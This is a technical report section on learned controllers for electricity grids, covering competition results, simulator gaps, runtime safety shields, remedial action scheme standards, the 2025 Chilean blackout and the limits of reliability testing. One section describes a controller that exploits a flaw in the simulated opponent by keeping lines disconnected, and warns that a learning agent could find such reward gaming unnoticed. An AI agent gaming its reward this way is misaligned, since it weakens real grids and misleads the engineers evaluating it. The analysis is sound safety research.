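The first competition, in 2019, used a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) reports that the winner first trained its agent to imitate good decisions and then improved it with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each action.

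In 2020 the organisers added an opponent that disconnected heavily loaded lines at random. Agents had to keep the grid running through 24 separate weeks of 2,016 steps each. A second track tested them on patterns of generation and demand that were absent from their training data. About 15 entrants beat the organisers' rule-based system on the track with the opponent, but only about half as many did so on the unfamiliar patterns, according to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021). The tracks differed in other ways too, but one would expect such a drop if many agents had overfitted to their training data.

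Agents that relied on learning alone had little success in the 2020 competition. Four of the top five entries on each track combined a learned agent with simulation, testing promising actions in the simulator before choosing one. *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* (2024) reports that one of the leading agents used no learning and worked through a prepared list of actions.

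The agent that won in 2022 used a method based on AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The agent searches a tree of possible action sequences and uses a neural network to choose which branches to explore. The second-placed team used brute-force search and a conventional optimiser. It had tried reinforcement learning but could not get better results, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The third-placed agent also used no learning. A learned agent won the 2023 competition, but it adjusted generation with the same optimiser that the second-placed team had used in 2022.

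Scores from this period were far below what a control room would need. On the scale used in 2022, an agent that does nothing scores 0 and one that completes every week scores 80, with up to 20 more for low costs and losses. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) reports 37.1 for an established learned agent and 37.9 for a greedy one, which takes whatever action looks best at the time, a difference well within the variation between runs. An improved agent scored 41.3 and survived a median of 1,232 steps, a little over four days of a simulated week.

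Scores from different years are hard to compare, because each competition used its own data. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) also warns that teams partly tailored their methods to the rules of a particular competition.

### Results from 2026

Zetto and colleagues returned to the 14-substation grid and ran old and new methods on it for up to 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

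| Agent | Average share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
| Basic deep Q-learning | 1.1% |
| Does nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, a common learning method, adjusting generators | 20.7% |
| PPO, switching substations and lines | 40.3% |
| PPO with a staged training course | 51.2% |
| PPO with adapted rewards and hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search with the survival reward | 98.4% |

The basic learner did about ten times worse than an agent that never acted, so a learned controller can be worse than none. PPO improved most with adapted rewards and hand-written rules. The search method did best, but it needed about 40 million training steps, compared with 100,000 for the PPO agent with rules. Zetto and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, and that the "intelligence" may lie more in the search and the physics-based rules.

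The 98.4 per cent figure also slightly overstates the performance an engineer could expect, because it averages the best point reached in each of four training runs. An engineer has to choose one version of the agent before knowing how well it will perform.

The 2026 competition used a grid with 186 lines and 62 generators. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered a controller that generates possible actions with conventional optimisation and a library of substation layouts. It simulates each action ten minutes ahead and carries out the best. It finished among the top five and completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test. The team had tried learned components in three places. In two of them, any benefit was too small to detect. In the third, an agent that chose actions directly did worse after training than before.

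The controller was fast enough, making 99 per cent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. It also performed well despite an error like the one that disabled MISO's live model in 2003. Because of how the competition platform ran the code, the formulas that proposed actions kept using the grid's original layout after lines had opened. Checking most proposals in a full simulation of the current layout compensated for this. In a real control room, the simulator's layout can also be wrong, so the same check might not catch the error.

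### Winning by a flaw in the rules

Part of the 2026 controller's success came from a quirk in the simulated opponent. In each of three regions, the opponent can disconnect lines from a fixed list. But the rules cancel the attack if any line on the list is already out of service, so Krame Kadurha and colleagues kept one listed line disconnected in each region whenever loading allowed.

In the team's own tests on 764 simulated weeks, deliberately opening lines cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62. The full controller completed 706 weeks, compared with 679 without this trick. The team describes the trick openly and notes that a different attacker could exploit the weakened network.

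This policy would be harmful on a real grid. Disconnecting a line in a region does not make lightning less likely to strike there, and it leaves less spare capacity when lightning does strike. The simulator also penalised reconnecting lines, which is ordinary good practice, because a reconnected line allowed new attacks. An agent that only reconnected lines completed 92 weeks, while one that did nothing completed 152.

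People designed this trick, but a learning algorithm could find a similar one without anyone noticing. It needs only a reward for survival and a rule that lets the unsafe action increase that reward. A test in the same simulator would show an improvement. Engineers would have to ask why the agent opens those lines, and whether the reason holds on a real grid, to find the flaw.

The same competition shows that a few test runs prove little. The controller could replace the three lines it had chosen if an alternative did better on ten sample weeks. The alternative led by 16.5 points in one trial and trailed by 4.2 in a later one.

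### What the simulator leaves out

Grid2Op passes the state of the network to a separate solver, which contains the equations for the grid. According to the documentation, this solver can be steady-state or dynamic. The usual choice is PandaPower, an open-source program that calculates the power flows once the grid has settled. The usual limits therefore come from how researchers set up the simulator, and a better solver could remove some of them.

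When the simulator uses a steady-state solver, it imitates protection by counting how many steps a line has been overloaded. It has no protection that reacts to voltage, though the documentation lists this as planned. The solver can calculate that voltage is too high, but no plant disconnects in response. The developers say they aim to model decisions that people could make, roughly minute by minute, and not the fast controls that are already automatic.

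Applied to the blackouts and solar trips described earlier, these choices leave out most of what mattered:

| Event | What happened | What the usual five-minute simulation would do |
|---|---|---|
| Western North America, 1996 | Power swings grew until the grid broke up | Skip about 75 four-second swings between one step and the next |
| Ohio, 2003 | Lines within their limits touched trees, and a relay then disconnected a line loaded above 120% | Include the tree contacts only as random outages, and keep the overloaded line in service for 15 minutes |
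| California, 2016 | A fault lasting 42 milliseconds made inverters miscalculate frequency | Leave out the distorted voltage wave and the inverters' reaction |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Plants tripped on high voltage, and the grid collapsed in under 90 seconds | Keep the plants connected, or end the episode if one disconnects |

The Ohio blackout fits the simulator best, because for an hour the problem was overloaded lines and people had time to act. But an agent trained in the simulator would have learned to avoid disconnecting customers, the only action that could have worked, because the episode ends when any customer loses power.

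The Spanish blackout shows a worse problem, because the formula can reward harmful actions. Reconnecting lines and cutting exports raised voltage in that blackout, yet both would normally increase the agent's reward under the formula e^(−u − 0.5n). A grid with every line connected and less than half loaded earns the maximum reward of 1, however high its voltage.

A dynamic solver would simulate the swings and some of the voltage trips, but training would take far longer. If each step took one second to simulate, the 40 million steps that the AlphaZero-style agent needed would take 463 days on one processor. Even an accurate solver needs the right trip settings, which the system operator in Spain did not have.

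Most competition agents also control the whole grid, while real grids have several control centres with different information. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test in which several agents share the task. Grid2Op's developers call it a research platform that has not run in "production".

### A runtime shield and its guarantee

One way to guard against unreliable agents is a runtime shield. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) puts one between a learned agent and the simulated grid. The shield simulates each action the agent proposes one step ahead and blocks it if the simulation predicts that any line will exceed its limit. Malik claims that this keeps the grid safe regardless of the quality of the agent or its training data.

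The experiments compare a flat agent, which chooses grid actions directly, with a hierarchical agent, whose learned upper layer picks a goal for the grid and whose lower layer carries it out. Malik trained the agents with PPO on the 14-substation grid. Each episode lasts at most 200 steps, or just under 17 simulated hours. In the stress test, a line fails at the start of each episode. Malik then moved the agents to a larger grid without retraining them.

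| Test | Agent | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Blocked actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line failure | Flat, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line failure | Flat, with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line failure | Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Flat, no shield | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Large grid | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
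| Large grid | Hierarchical, no shield | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Hierarchical, with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

The shield tripled the flat agent's survival time after a line failure, but the results contradict the claim that safety does not depend on the agent. With a shield, one agent survived 158 steps and the other survived all 200. The flat agent's average peak loading was 1.14, so lines exceeded the limit the shield was supposed to enforce. On the small grid without forced failures, an agent taking random actions screened for safety lasted 102 steps, while the learned agent with no shield lasted 164.

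The large-grid test can't show that the shield prevents blackouts, because every version survived to the end, including the flat agent with no shield. Malik also reports no results for a do-nothing agent. That would have been a demanding comparison, since Zetto and colleagues found that such an agent survived 847 steps on average on a 14-substation grid, more than four times the length of Malik's episodes, though Zetto's scenarios may have been easier. Malik's paper also looks unfinished, because it gives two different accounts of what follows a blocked action and still contains an instruction to replace its figures.

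### Why a shield can fail

A shield that only blocks actions cannot bring an already overloaded grid back within its limits. In the three-line example, one line has failed and the other two carry 105 megawatts each. Suppose the agent proposes cutting the distant wind farm, which would reduce the flow on each line to 101 megawatts. The shield predicts a loading of 1.01, which is still an overload, and blocks the action. In one of Malik's two accounts, the shield then does nothing, so the lines stay at 105 megawatts. In the other, it looks for the nearest safe action, but there may not be one.

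Blocking bad actions keeps a grid safe only if every safe state has at least one available action that leads to another safe state, whatever else happens. Malik's equation for the grid includes random disturbances such as line failures, but the shield's check leaves them out. With all three lines in service, the shield would therefore allow each to carry 98 megawatts, or 294 in total. The N-1 rule allows a total of only 200, because if one line failed at 294, the other two would have to carry 147 each.

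Malik names the one-step check as a limitation, and Krame Kadurha and colleagues give some evidence that looking further ahead helps. When lines are overloaded, their controller simulates up to 40 minutes ahead to see whether the grid survives. It completed 706 of the 764 weeks with that check and 688 without it. But its simulations also leave out unexpected line failures.

Even a shield that looked far ahead and checked every failure would depend on its model. If the predicted loading is ρ and the model's error is never more than ε, the true loading is at most ρ + ε. A shield that blocks everything above 0.98 therefore keeps lines within their limits only if ε is 0.02 or less. On the hot day in the earlier example, the lines could carry 90 megawatts instead of the 100 in the model. A line that was 98 per cent loaded in the model would really be at 98 / 90, or 109 per cent.

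Engineers can allow for errors of this kind by measuring them on the real grid and lowering the threshold, but this does not work for a mechanism that the model lacks. For example, no margin on line loading would have protected Spain, where the danger was high voltage on lightly loaded lines.

Experiments in Grid2Op don't reveal this weakness because the shield predicts the next step with the same kind of simulation that produces the outcome, so its model is nearly correct by construction. Malik acknowledges that real use would need a fast and reliable substitute model and proposes tests in more detailed simulators. Until someone measures how often a shield's predictions are wrong on a real grid, its record in simulation is weak evidence of how many dangerous actions it would miss.

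### Agents misled by small changes in their inputs

A shield also relies on the measurements it receives. Researchers in many fields have found that a small change to a neural network's input, chosen to mislead it, can completely change its output. Random errors of the same size usually have much less effect. Agents that use neural networks to switch substations may have the same weakness, so one that copes well with ordinary meter noise could still choose a harmful action when its inputs are slightly wrong in a particular way.

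Fixed rules can also be sensitive to small errors in a reading. An agent that acts only when a line is at least 98 per cent loaded will respond to a reading of 98.5 but not to one of 97.5. An engineer can see that threshold and decide whether an error near it would matter, whereas a neural network with hundreds of inputs has no such visible boundary.

Giving agents fewer inputs may make them harder to mislead. Zetto and colleagues found that agents given only line loadings learned faster and more steadily than agents given everything the simulator could supply, but they did not test how easily these agents could be misled. An agent given only line loadings also could not detect a voltage problem.

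Training against an opponent made agents more robust in the 2020 competition, but that opponent disconnected lines and did not tamper with measurements. A shield that relies on the same false measurements as the agent would not help either, for the reason given in the section on the 2003 blackout.

### Warnings and manual takeover

Competition agents send commands only to a simulator, but an agent running part of a real grid would also have to satisfy the control room staff.

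Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, list what control-room staff require of a new tool. It has to be accurate and available around the clock, and staff must be able to take manual control if it malfunctions. For an agent that acts alone, the last condition is useful only if someone knows when to take over. Grid2Op has a feature for practising this, in which the agent warns of any line whose loss it does not expect to handle. The simulator scores the warning when the opponent attacks that line:

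| Outcome within the set period after the attack | Agent had warned | Agent had not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout | +2 | −10 |

If the agent's chance of failure is p, a warning scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, and silence scores (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p. Warning is better when p is above 1/7, or about 14 per cent. A system operator could make the agent more cautious by increasing the penalty for an unannounced blackout.

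But the agent has to learn p from simulated failures, so it will give no useful warning of a kind of failure the simulator leaves out.

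## Automatic schemes that already act without an operator

Grid companies already let automatic schemes disconnect power stations, reroute supplies and cut the output of wind farms without an operator's approval. Engineers decided in advance what each scheme may do and when, so other engineers can check the design before anyone switches it on. The competition agents instead learned their behaviour by trial and error.

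### How a remedial action scheme works

NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the North American standard for these schemes, gives the example of a power plant that supplies its customers over two lines. Neither line can carry the plant's full output alone, so a scheme monitors both and reduces generation if either fails. If the plant were producing 900 megawatts and each line could carry 600, the scheme would have to cut at least 300 megawatts when a line failed.

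1. Arming: the scheme is ready to act whenever the plant produces more than 600 megawatts. Below that, one line can carry everything and the scheme stays off.
2. Detection: signals from the circuit breakers show that a line has opened.
3. Decision: fixed logic matches that outage to a preset response, here a cut of 300 megawatts.
4. Action: a communication link carries a trip signal to the plant, which disconnects enough generating units to make the cut.

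The surviving line then carries 600 megawatts instead of 900. The scheme does not have to calculate flows during the emergency, because engineers did those calculations when they designed it.

Without the scheme, the N-1 rule would limit the plant to 600 megawatts at all times. The scheme gives the owner another 300 megawatts of usable capacity without a new line, but the grid now depends on the scheme working.

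On 25 February 2025, the lines connecting northern Chile to the south opened, leaving the north with more generation than demand. Automatic schemes disconnected generating units, which kept the northern grid running for about four minutes, until other problems caused it to collapse.

### The terms of approval in North America

NERC's board adopted PRC-012-2, the third version of the standard, in May 2016, and FERC approved it in *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017). NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* allowed 36 months after the approval took effect, so the standard took effect in January 2021. It divides the work among the scheme's owner, a planning coordinator and a reliability coordinator, the regional role that MISO had in 2003.

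| Duty | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the design, logic and supporting studies | Owner | Before the scheme enters service, changes its function or retires |
| Review them and reply in writing | Reliability coordinator | Four months, or an agreed schedule |
| Resolve every reliability problem that the review finds | Owner | Before the scheme enters service |
| Re-evaluate the scheme on the grid as it now is | Planning coordinator | At least every five years |
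| Analyse each operation, and each failure to operate | Owner | 120 days, or an agreed schedule |
| Produce a plan to correct any deficiency | Owner | Six months |
| Test that the scheme functions | Owner | At least every six years, or twelve for a "limited impact" scheme |

NERC gave the review to the reliability coordinator because the coordinator has the widest view of the grid and is unlikely to have a stake in the scheme. A "limited impact" scheme is one that cannot contribute to a cascade, instability or voltage collapse, whether it fails to act or acts by mistake.

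These intervals are long. NERC gave owners six full years from the start date for the first functional test, so this standard might not require a test of an existing scheme until the end of 2026. A region can also add a lot of solar power in the five years between evaluations. The analysis after each operation partly makes up for the long intervals, but only for schemes that operate often.

Under the standard, if any one component of a scheme fails when the scheme is needed, the grid must still perform at the level the scheme was designed to achieve. If one component malfunctions and triggers the scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable without cascading failures, and flows and voltages must stay within their limits. Limited-impact schemes are exempt from both requirements.

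Meeting both conditions is harder than meeting either one alone, because extra equipment that prevents missed actions can cause mistaken ones. For example, a channel (a complete set of sensors, logic and communications) might have a 1 per cent chance of missing a real outage and a 1 per cent chance of tripping the plant by mistake.

| Arrangement | Misses a real outage | Trips by mistake |
|---|---|---|
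| One channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two channels, either of which can trip the plant | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two channels that must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three channels, two of which must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last arrangement performs well on both measures, but all of these figures assume that the channels fail independently. Checking one failed component at a time does not show what happens when a single cause disables or triggers several channels.

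An owner may adjust a threshold without a new review, for instance by arming the scheme at 450 megawatts instead of 500. Changing the logic, except to correct an error, requires a new review, and so does a change in the conditions the scheme monitors. If someone connects a new group of customers partway along one of the plant's two lines, that line becomes two, and the owner has to submit the scheme for review again with logic for three lines.

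### RTE's zone controllers

A preset scheme makes the same cut whether the surviving line is slightly or badly overloaded. In France, RTE is installing a more flexible controller on its 63- and 90-kilovolt networks, which must absorb growing amounts of wind and solar power. The controller relieves congestion by switching lines, curtailing plants and using batteries. *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)* (Parisot, 2025) describes a closed-loop controller that covers about ten substations and measures the effect of each action before choosing the next.

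The controller uses model predictive control. At each step, it takes the latest measurements and uses a model of its area to predict the flows that different sequences of actions would produce. It picks the cheapest sequence that keeps every line within its limit, carries out only the first action, then measures again and repeats. Looking ahead matters because a wind farm takes time to reduce its output, and a battery that is already full cannot absorb a later surge.

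Repeated measurements let this method correct for some errors in the model. Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts carries 108, and the model predicts that each megawatt cut at a wind farm takes 0.6 megawatts off the line. The controller cuts 8 / 0.6 = 13.3 megawatts. If the true effect is only 0.5 megawatts per megawatt cut, the line still carries 101.3. The controller measures the remaining overload, cuts another 2.2 megawatts, and brings the line down to 100.2.

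If the model's estimate of a correction's effect is s and the true effect is s*, each step multiplies the overload by (1 − s*/s). The overload shrinks as long as s*/s is between 0 and 2, so the controller can work even when the model is wrong by a large margin. If the true effect has the opposite sign, each correction makes the overload worse. If it is more than twice the model's estimate, the controller overshoots by more each time. If the line can carry only 90 megawatts but the controller assumes a higher limit, feedback will reliably bring the flow to that wrong limit.

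Engineers can check s on the real grid, because every routine correction gives them a measured result to compare with the prediction. Models of blackouts are much harder to check, because there may be only one suitable recording in a decade.

RTE limits what the zone controller may decide. In the architecture Parisot describes, a central layer in the control room uses forecasts for the whole grid, takes preventive action and sends target values to each area. The zone controller follows those targets and takes corrective action within seconds. As a last resort, protection at each substation acts within milliseconds to keep equipment and people safe.

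If communications fail, protection that relies on local measurements can still disconnect an overloaded line. Deciding what the zone controller should do in the meantime is harder. Holding its last command is reasonable on a calm evening, but if the wind is rising, the overload will grow until protection acts. Cutting every plant to a preset low output is safer for the lines but wastes energy each time a link fails. Both rules are simple enough to test in advance.

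CRE (2026), the French energy regulator, notes that RTE has sped up the installation of these controllers. The regulator gives a mixed assessment of the wider use of flexible generation and demand to relieve local congestion.

### Restoring power on local networks

Local distribution networks allow a direct comparison between automatic and operator-approved action. When a tree falls on a circuit, sensors locate the fault, and switches open on both sides of it. Another switch then connects the undamaged section beyond the fault to a neighbouring circuit. Engineers call this fault location, isolation and service restoration, or FLISR. Some utilities let the software carry out the whole sequence, while others require a control-room operator to approve the switching.

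The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers five utilities, which used these systems 266 times between April 2013 and March 2014. About 270,000 fewer customers lost power for more than five minutes than estimated without the systems.

| Mode | Time to act | Fewer customers interrupted | Fewer customer-minutes without power |
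|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automatic | Usually under 1 minute | 55% | 53% |
| Approved by an operator | 5 minutes or more | 35% | 47% |

The gap of 20 percentage points in customers interrupted exaggerates the benefit of removing the operator, because only interruptions longer than five minutes count. The six-point gap in minutes without power is closer to what customers would notice. Suppose a fault cuts off 1,000 customers, repairs take 100 minutes, and switching can restore 600 of them sooner. If the switching takes one minute, those 600 do not count as interrupted, a reduction of 60 per cent. If approval delays it to six minutes, all 1,000 count, and there is no reduction. Total minutes without power fall by 59 per cent with the one-minute switching and by 56 per cent with the six-minute switching.

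Even that gap may not come from automation alone. CenterPoint in Houston required approval, while Duke, Pepco Holdings and Southern Company ran fully automatic systems, and NSTAR in Massachusetts switched to automatic operation partway through. So the comparison is mostly between different companies, with different networks and weather. It supports the modest claim that customers of the utilities that gave up the approval step did at least as well.

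The Department of Energy found that fully automatic systems typically needed extensive validation and calibration, and that their communications had to be more resilient than the power lines because they must work when the lines are down. T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* reports that there are no standard performance tests for such systems and that EPRI is developing a framework for them. Utilities have been able to deploy these systems without standard tests partly because a mistake usually affects a few circuits, and crews can reverse it the same day.

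### The Chilean blackout

On 25 February 2025, automatic equipment in Chile acted by mistake on a line the whole country depended on. The resulting blackout cut off 98.5 per cent of the population between Arica in the far north and the island of Chiloé. The main account is *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025), by Chile's system operator, the Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional (the Coordinator).

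That afternoon a two-circuit 500-kilovolt line was carrying about 1,800 megawatts from solar and wind plants in the north towards Santiago. At 15:15:41 relays opened both circuits, although there was no fault anywhere on the grid. An automatic device reclosed one end of one circuit 1.3 seconds later, as designed, but the other end was still open, so this did not restore the flow of power.

The power moved to a weaker 220-kilovolt route alongside and swung so violently that protection opened that route too, splitting Chile's grid in two. The southern part collapsed about five seconds later and the northern part after about four minutes. Together they had been supplying 11,066 megawatts.

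The relays that opened the line use differential protection, which compares the current entering a line at one end with the current leaving at the other. On a healthy line the two match. The relays have to compare readings taken at the same instant, so they need a communication link and a shared time reference. On a 50-hertz grid, a timing error of one millisecond shifts one reading by 18 degrees. The relay then calculates a difference equal to 31 per cent of the line current (2 × sin 9°), even though the true difference is zero.

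Each circuit had two relay systems. A failure of the main communications module had already disabled the differential function in one system on each circuit, while the other system worked normally over a backup link. Interchile, the line's owner, reported that the disabled relays tripped unexpectedly as they resynchronised while communications were being restored. The company did not yet know exactly why, and reported no maintenance on the line's protection or communications in the previous 24 months. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025), a presentation by the Coordinator's manager of electrical studies, later attributed the trip to a manual attempt to resynchronise the module.

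The duplicate relays could not prevent this because either system could open the breakers alone, which guards against missed faults but makes mistaken trips more likely. The second circuit did not help either, because the same communications failure had affected the relays on both circuits. Velar reports that the grid was meeting the N-1 rule at the time, but a common-cause failure removed two circuits at once.

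### Why the southern grid did not recover

The loss of the line did not have to black out the country. The south had lost 2,114 megawatts of supply from the north, counting both routes, and automatic load shedding was supposed to restore the balance between supply and demand. According to Velar, frequency steadied briefly at 48.5 hertz, then fell by about 0.3 hertz per second to 47.5, the level at which Chilean rules allow generators to disconnect. Many generators disconnected, and the grid collapsed.

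During the decline, plants producing 1,450 megawatts disconnected earlier than they should have, and load shedding partly failed because of small generators on local networks. For example, if customers on a circuit use 10 megawatts and small solar plants on it supply 6, disconnecting the circuit reduces the load on the grid by only 4 megawatts.

In the Coordinator's simulations, the southern grid survived when every protection device worked correctly. Simulations by Chilean universities, which Velar plots against recorded frequency, also indicate that the blackout could have been avoided if generators had followed the rules and load shedding had worked. Global Transmission's *Chile's CEN publishes independent technical report on nationwide power outage* describes this work as an independent report by academics from three universities. Independence matters here because the Coordinator was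 under investigation.

These results were meant to show who was at fault, but they also show that a digital twin built from grid rules can mispredict how the grid will behave. A twin built from Chile's grid code would have predicted that the south of the country would survive the loss of the line, just as a twin built from Spain's rules would have predicted that Spanish plants would stay connected. If software had used the Chilean twin to decide how much power the line could safely carry, that prediction would have given no grounds for reducing the flow.

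The cause of the northern collapse is less clear. The Coordinator's study attributes it to high voltage, which disconnected generators and customers one after another, while Velar's presentation attributes it to low frequency. Both may be partly right, since generators that trip on high voltage leave the rest of the system short of power, which lowers frequency. Automatic schemes had corrected the north's surplus of generation, but the plants still connected did not control voltage well enough.

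Automatic equipment also failed during the recovery. Several power stations that were supposed to restart the grid could not synchronise with it. Regional centres lost SCADA, the system that carries measurements and commands between control rooms and substations, and one large transmission company was without it for three hours. La Tercera's *Apagón 25F* reports that the consultancy Quanta Technology audited the transmission company Transelec and concluded that the required tests would have revealed potential weaknesses in the power supply to a control building. Regular functional tests are well suited to finding a weak backup supply, but they would probably not have exposed the relay behaviour, which appeared only while a failed link was coming back.

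### Fines and changes in Chile

In February 2026, Chile's electricity regulator, the SEC, announced its first fines for the blackout. El Mostrador's *SEC entrega primeras multas por el blackout del 25-F* (2026) reports that Interchile received the largest, about 12.5 billion pesos, because it was directly responsible for the start of the blackout and had worked on its equipment without properly consulting the Coordinator. The SEC fined Transelec 5.5 billion pesos and Alfa Transmisora 3.5 billion for poorly maintaining backup equipment for SCADA. According to TVR, it later fined CGE Transmisión and Engie about 4.2 billion pesos each for the same reason.

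The SEC also fined the members of the Coordinator's governing council personally. It had charged that the Coordinator knew about high voltages, overloads and transfers near or above design limits, but did not act in time or adequately study extreme contingencies. In ADN Radio's *Solicitarán revisión de la sanción* (2026), the Coordinator replied that 1,800 megawatts was below the limit in its published studies and that the SEC had never questioned that limit. According to 24 Horas' *Apagón del 25F* (2026), an appeal court annulled the fines on five council members because the SEC had not proved specific negligent acts linking them to the blackout.

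According to Velar, the Coordinator told owners to correct the settings that had tripped their plants, replace failed communications modules and redesign the links so that backup channels are truly independent. It also began reviewing load shedding, remedial action schemes and recovery plans, and asked for better models of inverter-based plants. Cooperativa's *Coordinador eléctrico* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the head of the Coordinator's council described a plan of 20 measures to contain the effects of disturbances.

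### What a learned controller would lack

The relays in Chile tripped a healthy line even though they had one action and a precise trigger, and engineers had used differential protection for decades. But within three weeks, investigators could identify the function that had operated, its state and the event that triggered it, although the underlying defect took longer to find.

PRC-012-2 depends on that kind of traceability because it requires the owner to list the conditions that trigger a scheme and the actions it will take. An engineer can check all 2³ = 8 combinations for a scheme that monitors three lines, each in or out of service, but 40 such inputs have more than a trillion combinations. A neural network usually takes in continuous measurements as well, so no list of its triggers could be complete.

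After each operation, the owner also has to determine whether the scheme responded as designed. A learned controller has no written design for each situation. Engineers can judge whether its action turned out well, but a poor decision may turn out well by luck. A change of logic also requires a new review, which can take four months, so a controller that retrained every week would change again before the review was finished.

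Software that uses machine learning can still be approved if its authority is narrow enough. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues, 2023), an IEEE working group report, describes a neural network already in use that detects whether an arc on a disconnected line has gone out, so that a relay can safely reconnect the line. The network makes only this one check on one line, and if it is wrong, ordinary protection can disconnect the line again. The working group's criteria for accepting such tools include introducing them gradually, testing the main risk scenarios and providing redundancy in case they fail.

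The same reasoning could apply to a larger controller. Suppose a learned controller is allowed to cut the output of ten wind farms by at most 20 megawatts each. Its largest mistaken cut is 200 megawatts, and engineers can simulate that without understanding how the controller chooses its cuts. They would also have to simulate what happens if it fails to act when the grid needs a cut. For comparison, WECC's rules treated a scheme as local only if its failure to operate would result in the loss of less than 300 megawatts of demand and less than 1,000 megawatts of generation, among other conditions.

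This approach does not suit an agent that can switch substations anywhere on a grid. The agent's worst mistake might cause a cascading failure, and finding that mistake would itself be a research project, because the 118-substation competition grid allows about 4.9 billion sequences of just two switching actions.

### Safe schemes that interfere with one another

Controllers whose individual limits are safe can still cause harm when several act together. Suppose a grid keeps 500 megawatts in reserve, and two owners each have a scheme that trips 300 megawatts of generation when the same line fails. The reserve can cover either scheme alone, but if both act, the grid loses 600 megawatts and frequency may fall far enough to disconnect customers.

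PRC-012-2 therefore requires the reviewer, and later the planning coordinator, to check that a scheme avoids harmful interactions with other schemes and with protection. The number of possible combinations grows quickly as schemes are added. Forty schemes form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, though most are too far apart to affect each other. The check relies on a model of the grid, so it will miss interactions involving a device whose settings are wrong in the model.

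An interaction of this kind occurred in southern Chile. Load-shedding relays, small generators on the same circuits and the protection of large power plants all responded to the same fall in frequency, but their different owners had set them separately. The load shedding could have worked if the generators had stayed connected. Even with the early loss of some generators, the grid might have survived if the load shedding had worked fully.

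Closed-loop controllers can interfere with each other even when their models are perfect. Suppose several zone controllers detect the same overload on a line. Each cuts enough output to remove the whole overload, and each restores output to fill any spare capacity. If N controllers act at the same moment, each step multiplies the gap between the line's flow and its limit by (1 − N). A single controller removes the overload in one step. Two controllers turn an 8-megawatt overload into 8 megawatts of unused capacity, then back into an overload, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With three controllers, the gap doubles in size at every step.

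Delays, limits on the speed of each change and small differences in timing would reduce this. A more dependable remedy is to make one controller responsible for each line, or to have a higher layer divide the correction among the controllers. The central layer in RTE's design has such a coordinating role. If learned controllers take over individual zones, engineers will have to test them together, and again whenever one is retrained.

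## Testing a controller against rare events

The most direct way to test a controller is to run it and count its failures. If those failures are as rare as blackouts, counting enough of them would take longer than any controller is likely to stay in service without being changed.

Suppose a controller fails at random, on average λ times a year. Its chance of getting through T years without a failure is e^(−λT). Engineers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any λ that would make a failure-free record less than 5 per cent likely. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives an upper limit of λ ≈ 3/T. After ten years without a failure, the true rate could still be 0.3 a year, or one failure every 40 months on average. The controller needs about 30 failure-free years to support a claim that it fails less than once a decade on average, and about 300 to support a claim of less than once a century.

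Two papers from 1993 explain why this is hard to get around. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli applied the same model of random failures to systems such as flight controls. If a system has one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. For that observer, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 30 years without a failure, the observer would give a controller a 75 per cent chance of lasting another ten years and a 50 per cent chance of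 lasting another 30.

The 30 years must also come from one unchanged system. A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long run without trouble can show that it has not. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour far more than a typical repair does. Even successful repairs bring diminishing returns. For one command-and-control system in their paper, making the average time between failures 3.6 times as long took almost twelve times as much total testing.

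Running many copies of a controller gives only limited evidence about rare failures. If RTE ran 30 identical zone controllers for a year without a failure, it could claim that each one fails less than once in ten years. But 30 controllers that each fail once in ten years would together produce three failures a year. To show that the whole group fails less than once in ten years, RTE would still need to run it for 30 years. The one-year test would also expose all 30 controllers to the same winter.

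Most of those years would be uneventful, so it makes more sense to count an emergency controller's failures per emergency. If a grid has two serious emergencies a year, a controller with a perfect 30-year record has handled 60 of them, and its true failure rate could still be about 5 per cent per emergency.

Simulations can run faster than real time. Butler and Finelli found that this helps little in testing flight controls, which take in new data ten or more times a second, but that it could help with slow systems that can be simulated quickly. A competition agent decides every five minutes, so 30 years contain only 3.2 million decisions. The 2026 controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues made nearly all of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, and at that speed 30 years would take four weeks on one processor. Someone still has to check whether each decision was correct, and the simulated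 years have to include the right emergencies.

### Too many combinations to list

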